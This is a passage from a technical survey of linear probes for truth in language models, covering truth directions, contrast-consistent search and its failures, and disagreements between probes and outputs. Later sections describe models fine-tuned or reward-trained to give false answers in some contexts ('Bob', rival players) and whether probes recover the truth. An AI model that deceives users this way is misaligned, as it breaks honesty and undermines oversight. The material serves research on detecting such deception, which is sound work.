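A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. For negated statements the line from false to true is t_G − t_P, and the cosine of the angle between the two is

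(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This explains all three arrangements in LLaMA-2-13B. If b is much longer than a, the cosine is close to −1 and the sets separate in opposite directions. If a and b are equally long, the cosine is 0 and the affirmative probe does no better than guessing on negations. If a is much longer, one probe works for both sets.

Under this formula, k-means with two clusters splits the four positions along the longer direction. If b is larger than a, it groups "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France", so the clusters reflect whether the city is in the country. All this assumes that the researcher first subtracts each dataset's average, as Marks and Tegmark did. Otherwise, the plot would also contain a shift between affirmative and negated statements that is unrelated to truth.

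Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions, t_G and t_P, by least squares to six topics and their negations, using layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. True and false statements, both affirmative and negated, separated along t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fit, t_P had AUROCs near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. A classifier built on t_G was right 94% of the time on unseen topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement. On 104 role-play replies in which the model had clearly lied or clearly told the truth, the t_G classifier scored 94% and logistic regression 79%.

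Despite these scores, the two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw hidden states. Their share rises above 60% once the researchers subtract each dataset's average and then average its true and false statements separately, which requires labels. After the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The city statements must therefore have another feature that correlates with truth only there.

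### Different tasks, different directions

Probes differ more between tasks than between simple statements. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets that cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well among the factual-recall datasets but mostly poorly elsewhere. In the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they forced each probe to use only a few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

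They also made a two-dimensional map of the hidden states with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. The answers grouped by task, and the difference between correct and incorrect ones was secondary. This explains why clustering a mixed collection would recover the tasks. It is weaker evidence that truth has a different direction in each task, because the same direction can separate true from false in two groups that lie far apart.

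"Orthogonal" also overstates the separation in some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be far more overlap than expected by chance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions for school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10 in absolute value.

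Background text can also change the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared truth directions for the same statements with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and came closer together in the middle layers, but never coincided. If only some statements in a dataset came with such a passage, this difference alone would blur the clusters.

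### From general to specific

A single direction can work for two sets of statements even when the probes trained on each set have a low cosine. In the Paris example with a = b, the affirmative probe t_G + t_P and the negated probe t_G − t_P are at right angles, and neither works on the other's statements. Their sum, 2t_G, separates true from false statements in both sets.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It proposes that a model has many truth directions, some more general than others, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others but failed when the model gave up its own answer to a science question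 to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

The paper also has a better way to compare probes. The usual cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, including thousands in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues replace it with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. The new measure gives 0.98, because the second axis hardly affects the scores. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

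That figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe will do well to the extent that its scores agree with the first one's. The measure needs a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. But it does suggest caution about inferring separate notions of truth from the low cosines in the two studies of tasks, since both used the ordinary cosine.

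A probe that works on every domain does not necessarily show that the domains share a truth feature. If seven tasks had seven unrelated truth directions, and answers to each task varied only along their own, the sum of the seven would still separate correct from incorrect answers in every task. When Azizian and colleagues added up their seven probes, the sum worked about as well as one probe trained on all the tasks, and both were only slightly worse than the separate probes. A better test is to leave a domain out of training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance fell substantially on every task. It remained below that of the task's own probe even when they used labels from the left-out task to find the best combination of the other six. The simple statements of Bürger and colleagues pass this kind of test, because probes trained on some topics also work on unseen ones. The evidence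 for a shared direction is therefore good for short factual claims but weak for the correctness of answers across dissimilar tasks.

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions specific to individual domains. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this until they had removed most of what the domains share. New probes trained on what remained were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and they acknowledge that it may have left subtle cues, which could explain some of what these probes found.

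The specific directions do influence the output somewhat, though. Shifting an 8B Llama model along them raised the log probability of correct answers to factual questions, relative to wrong ones, by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Shifting it along the general direction lowered the relative log probability by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for monitoring many domains may not be the one the model uses when it answers.

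### How a truth direction can arise in training

Language models aren't trained to label statements as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth still helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to occur together. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model that represents the claim as false can give more probability to a second falsehood. This clustering occurs in ordinary text, but it is modest. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events that annotators were certain about had not happened. Pairs of events that had not happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

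Their artificial data reduce this to four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the last token better if it also registers whether the first attribute was correct. With many possible attributes, the gain in bits is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

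The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and nothing if all are. When 99% were true, a one-layer model learned the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all were.

The one-layer model computes truth by subtracting the attribute it has read from the one it has stored for the subject. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector, which normalisation then scales up, so the model predicts the next attribute with more confidence. If large models do something similar, the match signal alone would behave like the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, because in "Paris is not in France" the city and country match but the statement is false. The model would need a further step to account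 for "not". This would fit the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction that separates true from false statements is reversed when the statements are negated.

Small transformers trained on real CounterFact sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, which was not trained for this study, putting two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct ending about 4.5 times less probable than putting two true ones there. Shifting the hidden states towards the true side partly reversed such effects. These tests support the idea that the model tracks the reliability of its context, but they don't establish that it learned to do so in the way the one-layer model did. The artificial data had a single kind of fact and random errors, whereas real falsehoods are often plausible and widely repeated. In this account, "true"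 means the attribute that the training text most often gives for a subject, so a direction learned this way could mark a popular misconception as true.

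## Finding truth without labels: contrast pairs and clustering

Principal component analysis separated true city statements from false ones because Marks and Tegmark had built a dataset in which little else varied. Contrast pairs are meant to isolate truth in the same way for ordinary questions on any topic. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used them to train a probe without labels, a method they called contrast-consistent search. They wanted to avoid relying on human labels because these contain errors, and because people may be unable to label questions beyond human ability.

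### Contrast-consistent search

For example, a researcher writes the question "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", then runs both texts through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The two hidden states also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average of each group:

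yᵢ = hᵢ(yes) − m(yes), nᵢ = hᵢ(no) − m(no)

Here m(yes) is the average hidden state of all the texts ending in "Yes", and m(no) is the average for those ending in "No". Subtracting these averages only works if each answer is correct reasonably often. If "Yes" were correct for every question, every text ending in "Yes" would be true and every text ending in "No" would be false, so the subtraction would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

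A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

pᵢ⁺ = σ(w · yᵢ + b), pᵢ⁻ = σ(w · nᵢ + b)

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(pᵢ⁺ + pᵢ⁻ − 1)² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. It would also be zero for a probe that always gave 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The probe's final estimate that the answer is "Yes" is the average of pᵢ⁺ and 1 − pᵢ⁻, which is 0.85 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

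The training loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If a probe's probabilities for each contrast pair add up to one, a probe that reverses every answer has exactly the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the labels and means that no score can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that the probe assigns to the joined statement is therefore the false one. This method, which the reported scores don't use, assumes that the model and the probe both handle "and" correctly.

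### Why differences remove topic

Subtracting one half of a pair from the other gives δᵢ = yᵢ − nᵢ, which cancels whatever the two halves share. In the earlier worked example, topic had a standard deviation of 10, while true and false statements had means of 1 and −1 along the truth axis. Both halves of a pair have the same topic, so topic contributes nothing to δ. Along the truth axis, δ is about 2 if "Yes" is right and about −2 if "No" is right. If the noise in the two halves is independent, its standard deviation in δ is 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. The truth axis's share of the variance rises from 1.2% among single statements to 100% among the differences.

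In a real model the topic will not cancel completely, because the hidden state at the last token depends on the question and the answer together. Truth still remains the first principal component if the leftover topic has a standard deviation below 2.1, about a fifth of its original value, because the variance of δ along the truth axis is 2² + 0.71² = 4.5.

The margin is much smaller for the hard questions, where the class means were 0.2 and −0.2. The leftover topic must then stay below 0.81, about 8% of the original. Even with perfect cancellation, the two groups would be only 1.1 standard deviations apart, which is too close to produce two peaks. The AUROC along the truth axis would still rise from 0.71 to 0.79. So contrast pairs can improve a reading near the limit of a model's ability without making clusters appear.

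### Clustering the differences

If truth is the main source of variation in the differences, ordinary clustering should find it without a special loss. Burns and colleagues tested two versions of this method, which they called contrastive representation clustering. The simpler version projects each question's difference onto the top principal component of all the differences and classifies the question by whether the result is above or below zero.

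The other version, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. The reason for it is that variance depends on scale: one layer could stretch a direction and the next could shrink it again without any effect on the output. The search therefore minimises a ratio that doesn't depend on scale:

(variance of the scores below 0 + variance of the scores above 0) / variance of all scores

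where the score of a question is w · δᵢ. In the worked example the truth direction has a ratio of 0.22 for the easy questions and 0.71 for the hard ones. A direction with no truth in it, along which the scores follow a single normal distribution, has a ratio of 0.73. For hard questions like these, the search has almost nothing to go on.

The experiments used six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, topic classification, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, split 60/40 between training and testing, and each dataset had about nine different prompts. The baseline was the model's zero-shot output, which is the answer it gives when the prompt contains no solved examples. A calibrated version shifted the threshold on the logit difference between the two answers until the model gave each one half the time. The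 averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot output | 53.2% | 55.4% | 76.8% | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot output | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | 61.9% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
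| Contrast-consistent search | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

Contrast-consistent search beat the calibrated output by 4 percentage points on average. Much of this gain came from T5, which improved by 12.7 points. The other four models gained 1.9 points on average, though one of them, RoBERTa, lost 2.2. Labels would have added another 12.5 points, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information that none of the unlabelled methods found.

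These results are consistent with the linear relation between logits and the last hidden state. The model computes its answer from a hidden state that comes before the answer, while the probe uses hidden states from texts that already include it. For T5 and UnifiedQA, the probe used the encoder's hidden states, which are even further from the logits.

Clustering alone achieved about three quarters of the gain, which suggests that the contrast pairs did most of the work. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the methods behave so similarly. Let X = w · yᵢ and Y = w · nᵢ be the scores of the two halves. Both average zero after the subtraction of group means, so

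Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The differences therefore tend to vary a lot along a direction with a low loss, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most.

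Burns and colleagues found that the probes transferred between tasks, which supports the view that they track something general. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews had an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

### Random probes and many good directions

Fabien Roger, whose March 2023 blog post supplied the earlier GPT-J example, repeated some of these experiments with UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy datasets, untrained probes with random weights averaged 75%. Contrast-consistent search did better, but not by a huge margin, so 50% is the wrong baseline for judging what its training adds.

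Choosing the better sign on the test set helps random probes a little, but the salience of truth in the differences can help them much more. Suppose truth accounts for half the variance of the differences and the other half is noise spread evenly over a great many axes. A random direction with the better of its two signs is then right 75% of the time on average. The random-probe result thus weakens the case for the special loss and strengthens the case for contrast pairs. Collin Burns, replying to Roger, agreed with most of the findings and mainly disputed their interpretation. Burns took the success of random directions as a little more evidence that truth-related directions can be salient.

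Roger also ran the search 20 times in succession, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% with the first direction to 91% with the second. High accuracy therefore can't single out one direction as the model's own representation of truth. The result is still compatible with a single truth direction, because directions at right angles to each other can all separate true items from false ones even when the two groups differ along only one line. If all true items are at (1, 1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, −1), for instance, each of the three axes separates them perfectly.

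When Roger removed the difference between the labelled centroids from the hidden states, the accuracy of new probes fell to about 50%. The removal makes the two class averages equal, which is enough to defeat a linear probe by the theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, so the drop doesn't prove that one direction holds all the information.

On new questions, trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that gives 0.4 to every text, even though most of their answers were right. The constant probe's loss is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. The trained probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, and still got the answer right because the correct half scored higher. So they were not reliably consistent in the way that motivated the method.

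Burns did not consider the distinction between training and test data essential, because the method is unsupervised. A researcher can fit the probe to the questions that need answers, but a low loss on those questions is weak evidence of truth, because many directions can fit a small dataset.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over other features. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question begins with "What". Let f be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set

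p⁺ = f, p⁻ = 1 − f

A probe that only detects "What" achieves a perfect loss. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too. The final estimate is (f + 1 − (1 − f)) / 2 = f.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, we can build a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. The consistency loss does not change, because it squares p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the replacement only changes the sign of that term. The original confidence loss might change, since it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, so they use a symmetric version, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which stays the same. The new probe then has the same total loss as the old one but sorts the questions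 into the arbitrarily chosen groups.

The theorems concern lists of probabilities and don't show that a linear probe can produce a given list or that training would find it. But when there are fewer training pairs than coordinates, as in these experiments, some linear probe will fit almost any pattern. The result then depends on which pattern training finds, and the variance formula suggests that it will be the most salient one.

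### When another feature wins

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, using film reviews, where the right answer was the review's sentiment. They added "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the pairs by the added word and did no better than chance on sentiment. The results of contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting weights, and many runs sorted the pairs perfectly by the added word. Logistic regression trained with labels still predicted sentiment well, so the hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones.

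This result is puzzling because both halves of a pair contain the same added word, which should cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. A blog post on the work by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, together with the comments below it, explains how the word can still affect the difference. Let r be 1 if the text ends by calling the review "positive" and −1 if it says "negative", and let k be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The feature k cancels, but models also appear to represent combinations of two features along their own directions. The combination r × k equals k in one half and −k in the other, so the halves differ by 2k. Subtracting the group means doesn't remove this difference, because k averages zero.

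Truth has the same form here. If s is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, a label is correct when r × s = 1. Contrast pairs remove features that belong to the question alone, but they don't separate the combination of label and sentiment from combinations of label and anything else.

A more realistic version of the experiment inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was more resistant and showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have detected only whether the label and her stated opinion were the same word, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

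In a subtler test, Alice gave no opinion on the text, but the prompt explained that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. In almost half its runs, contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answers for those texts, while principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. This finding is less certain because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

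Methods that don't use labels can also fail without an added distraction. With T5-11B, they performed at about chance when choosing a text's topic, although logistic regression, which uses labels, solved the task. The information was linearly available but evidently not salient enough for the other methods to find. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt affected results on questions about common misconceptions.

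Burns and Farquhar and colleagues disagree more fundamentally about how many features resemble truth. Burns suggested that a model would have only a few, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe helps a model predict text. Their evidence for this is thin. They tried to show that contrast-consistent search could recover the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

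*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports a more favourable result for models trained to give untruthful answers in some contexts. Probes on the models' middle layers generalised well from easy examples to hard ones, and from truthful contexts to untruthful ones, whether or not the probes were trained with labels. Unsupervised probes can therefore find knowledge that the output contradicts, at least in models trained this way.

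### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two hidden states of each pair, which largely cancels truth and the answer word but keeps features that both halves share, such as "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by their averages. Within each cluster, they normalise the hidden states separately for the two kinds of ending, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

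This works because the distraction is constant within a cluster. Among the "Banana" pairs, r × k is 1 in every text ending in "positive" and −1 in every text ending in "negative", so subtracting the means removes it. The combination r × s, which represents truth, remains because it still varies from one review to the next.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B. With random words added, it raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the top principal component from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. With Alice's opinion added, the method raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.56 to 0.77, but that of the top principal component only from 0.68 to 0.69. It did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of prompts, which they regard as a separate problem.

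Whether the repair works depends on which features the algorithm clusters by. A review's sentiment, like the distraction, is the same in both halves of its pair, so it survives the averaging. If the algorithm grouped favourable reviews together, "positive" would be the right label for every text in that cluster, and the normalisation would remove the truth signal along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information related to knowledge, and say this assumption needs further study.

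*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied an extended version of contrast-consistent search to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements to test whether a probe's scores reverse when a statement's meaning does. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" lowered the scores of the models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. But the study measures consistency about harmful claims, and doesn't show that a probe trained without labels will track truth rather than a more salient feature.

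Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that cluster normalisation brought no appreciable improvement when they added a professor's opinion to maths problems. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on political claims from a fact-checking website, where the claims' political leaning was already a distraction. Even when the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, the predictions of contrast-consistent search and the top principal component matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Part of the reason may be that a model of this size doesn't know whether many of the claims are true, which would make its truth signal weaker than the political one.

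## When a probe and the model's answer disagree

Training a probe with labels makes it less likely to track an added word or a claim's political leaning instead of truth, but the probe still often disagrees with the model's output. By 2023, several studies had compared these disagreements to lying, on the view that the model's hidden states represent a statement as false while its output affirms it. Liu and colleagues checked how many disagreements fit that description.

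### Outputs and probes on three datasets

They used two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches. SciQ contains science exam questions, for which they kept only the correct answer and one wrong one. CREAK contains true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote. The output readout was whichever of the two answers the model gave the higher probability. The probe was a logistic regression trained on labelled questions from the same dataset. Its input was the last layer's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer.

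| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe does better in every row, but only the SciQ rows compare two readouts that both work. The answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is normally "yes", so always answering "yes" would do about as well as anything in the first two rows. On CREAK, the outputs are barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment. They thought it likely, especially for CREAK, that better prompts exist and would substantially change the pattern of disagreements.

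### Three kinds of disagreement

Both readouts give probabilities, so a disagreement can involve a confident error or a near tie. Liu and colleagues sort disagreements by how confident each readout is. The questions below are invented, and the numbers are the probabilities each readout gives to the correct answer.

| Kind | Question | Correct answer | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Did Marie Curie discover penicillin? | no | 0.05 | 0.55 |
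| "Deception" | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | no | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Heterogeneity | Is mercury a metal? | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Heterogeneity | Do spiders have eight legs? | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 |

In both confabulation and "deception", the output gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The probe has low confidence in confabulation, but in "deception" it gives the right answer with high confidence. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because this pattern alone doesn't show an intention to mislead. Heterogeneity is a property of a whole dataset and has two rows because the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

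Most of the disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence, and the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. A poor prompt is a more likely explanation on CREAK than on the other datasets, so even these cases are weak evidence that the models represented the correct answer internally but gave a different one.

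### Why better calibration helps the probe

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' lead to better calibration. The probes on GPT-J were well calibrated, while the model's outputs were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets.

Calibration doesn't raise accuracy by itself, since shrinking every logit difference lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. But when the hidden states carry little information about a question, a calibrated probe can be more accurate than the model's output without being confident. Suppose there are 200 such questions, half of them with the answer "true", and the best possible reading of the hidden states gets 55% right. An output that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 every time gets 100 right. A calibrated probe gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.55 each time and gets 110 right.

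GPT-J's outputs may also favour one answer on CREAK, and a probe's constant term would correct for that offset. The outputs' AUROC, or their accuracy with a threshold fitted on a few labelled claims, would show how much of the 20-point gap remains when the outputs get the same correction, which the accuracies alone can't show.

### What the combination shows

To combine the readouts, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of their probabilities:

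P(combined) = λ × P(probe) + (1 − λ) × P(output)

They chose λ using 500 validation questions from each dataset. With λ = 0.5, the correct answers to the mercury and spider questions both score 0.70, so the combination gets both questions right, while each readout alone gets only one right. In the experiments, the combination beat the probe in four of the six cases, by 1.9 points for GPT-J on SciQ, 0.9 for GPT-2 XL on SciQ, and at most 0.3 in the other two.

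The gain on SciQ shows that the probe missed something the output used. It doesn't follow that the model must encode some of this information non-linearly, as Liu and colleagues conclude, because their probe reads the hidden state after the proposed answer, while the model computes the answer's probability from earlier states. Averaging can also cancel some of the probe's own errors, even if all the information is encoded linearly.

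### Giving the output labels too

Because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the outputs were not, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs and tested its output again. The fine-tuned model's output scored higher than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lower by 1.7 on BoolQ.

On SciQ, this puts the fine-tuned output at about 85.7%, or 9.6 points above the original output, while the probe's lead was only 2.7 points. Labels therefore improved the output more than moving to the hidden states did. The comparison now favours the output in one respect, though, because fine-tuning can change the weights that compute the hidden states and a probe has to take those states as they are. Fitting only a threshold and a scale to the original output would be a closer match. In any case, the lead of a trained probe over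 an untrained output is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. (Ranking many possible answers to one question is a separate test.)

### Disagreement that appears during a conversation

With a newer model, the readouts can start level and separate later. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short trivia questions, then had the user call the answer wrong and propose a plausible false one. The model answered again, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The probe was trained on first answers only and scored on questions outside its training set. These are the AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones:

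| Readout | First answer | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

After the user's message, P(True), which is read from the model's output, was clearly the best of the three readouts. The probability of the answer is also an output readout, but it got worse along with the probe, so the difference was not simply between outputs and hidden states. When the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model gave the user's false answer and then, when asked, put a low probability on that answer being true.

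The probe's scores seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. When the user just asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score for that answer rose by 0.32 on average. This result held for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models when Tran scored them on questions not used to train the probe.

### Models trained to answer falsely

These experiments have no independent check on whether the model had the right answer. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by training a model to answer the same kind of question correctly in one context and wrongly in another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, the source of the earlier result on middle-layer probes.

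The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's sum has its first digit raised by one, so the model should accept 24 + 13 = 47 for Bob and reject 37. For reviews, Bob's answer depends on whether certain positive words appear. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks, which gave 96 quirky models.

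They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob, using items where the two characters' answers differ. On these items, a probe that follows the truth has an AUROC near 1, and one that follows Bob's answers has an AUROC near 0. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth. Results were less predictable in later layers, where some probes followed Bob's answers.

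To summarise the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice, and the floor is that of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty was measured by the size of the smaller number. The best method in this test had an average AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap, calculated from the unrounded values.

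The choice of layer matters a lot in this test, and a researcher can't make it by checking Bob's answers against labels, because those labels would not be available in practice. Mallen and colleagues instead chose the earliest layer at which the probe was nearly as good on Alice's questions as at its best layer. Contrast-consistent search recovered only 54% of the gap on the harder test, but it rarely switched to following Bob's answers.

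The truth was still present at the last layer. Probes trained there on correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The late-layer failures therefore came from the direction the probes had learned from Alice's prompts.

These models are a favourable case for probing, however. Each one must still answer correctly for Alice, which favours computing the truth before the name affects the answer. Most of the models also received only small updates to their weights. When the researchers updated all the weights, the best method's share of the gap on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. A model trained to give false answers in every context might preserve less of the truth in its hidden states.

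### Truth or the expected answer

Mallen and colleagues note an ambiguity in training a probe only on Alice's prompts. If the model always answers those prompts correctly, the labels for "this answer is true" and "the model will give this answer" are identical. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which this ambiguity can completely reverse a probe.

Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and says whether the user is an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns new letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards for playing this game gave rivals the false value every time.

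At the last layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals. Because the expected answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth,

AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

so the same probes predicted the false answers with an AUROC of 0.994. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth. But probes trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit on the same hidden states. Probes trained only on allies also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which fits the pattern in the quirky models.

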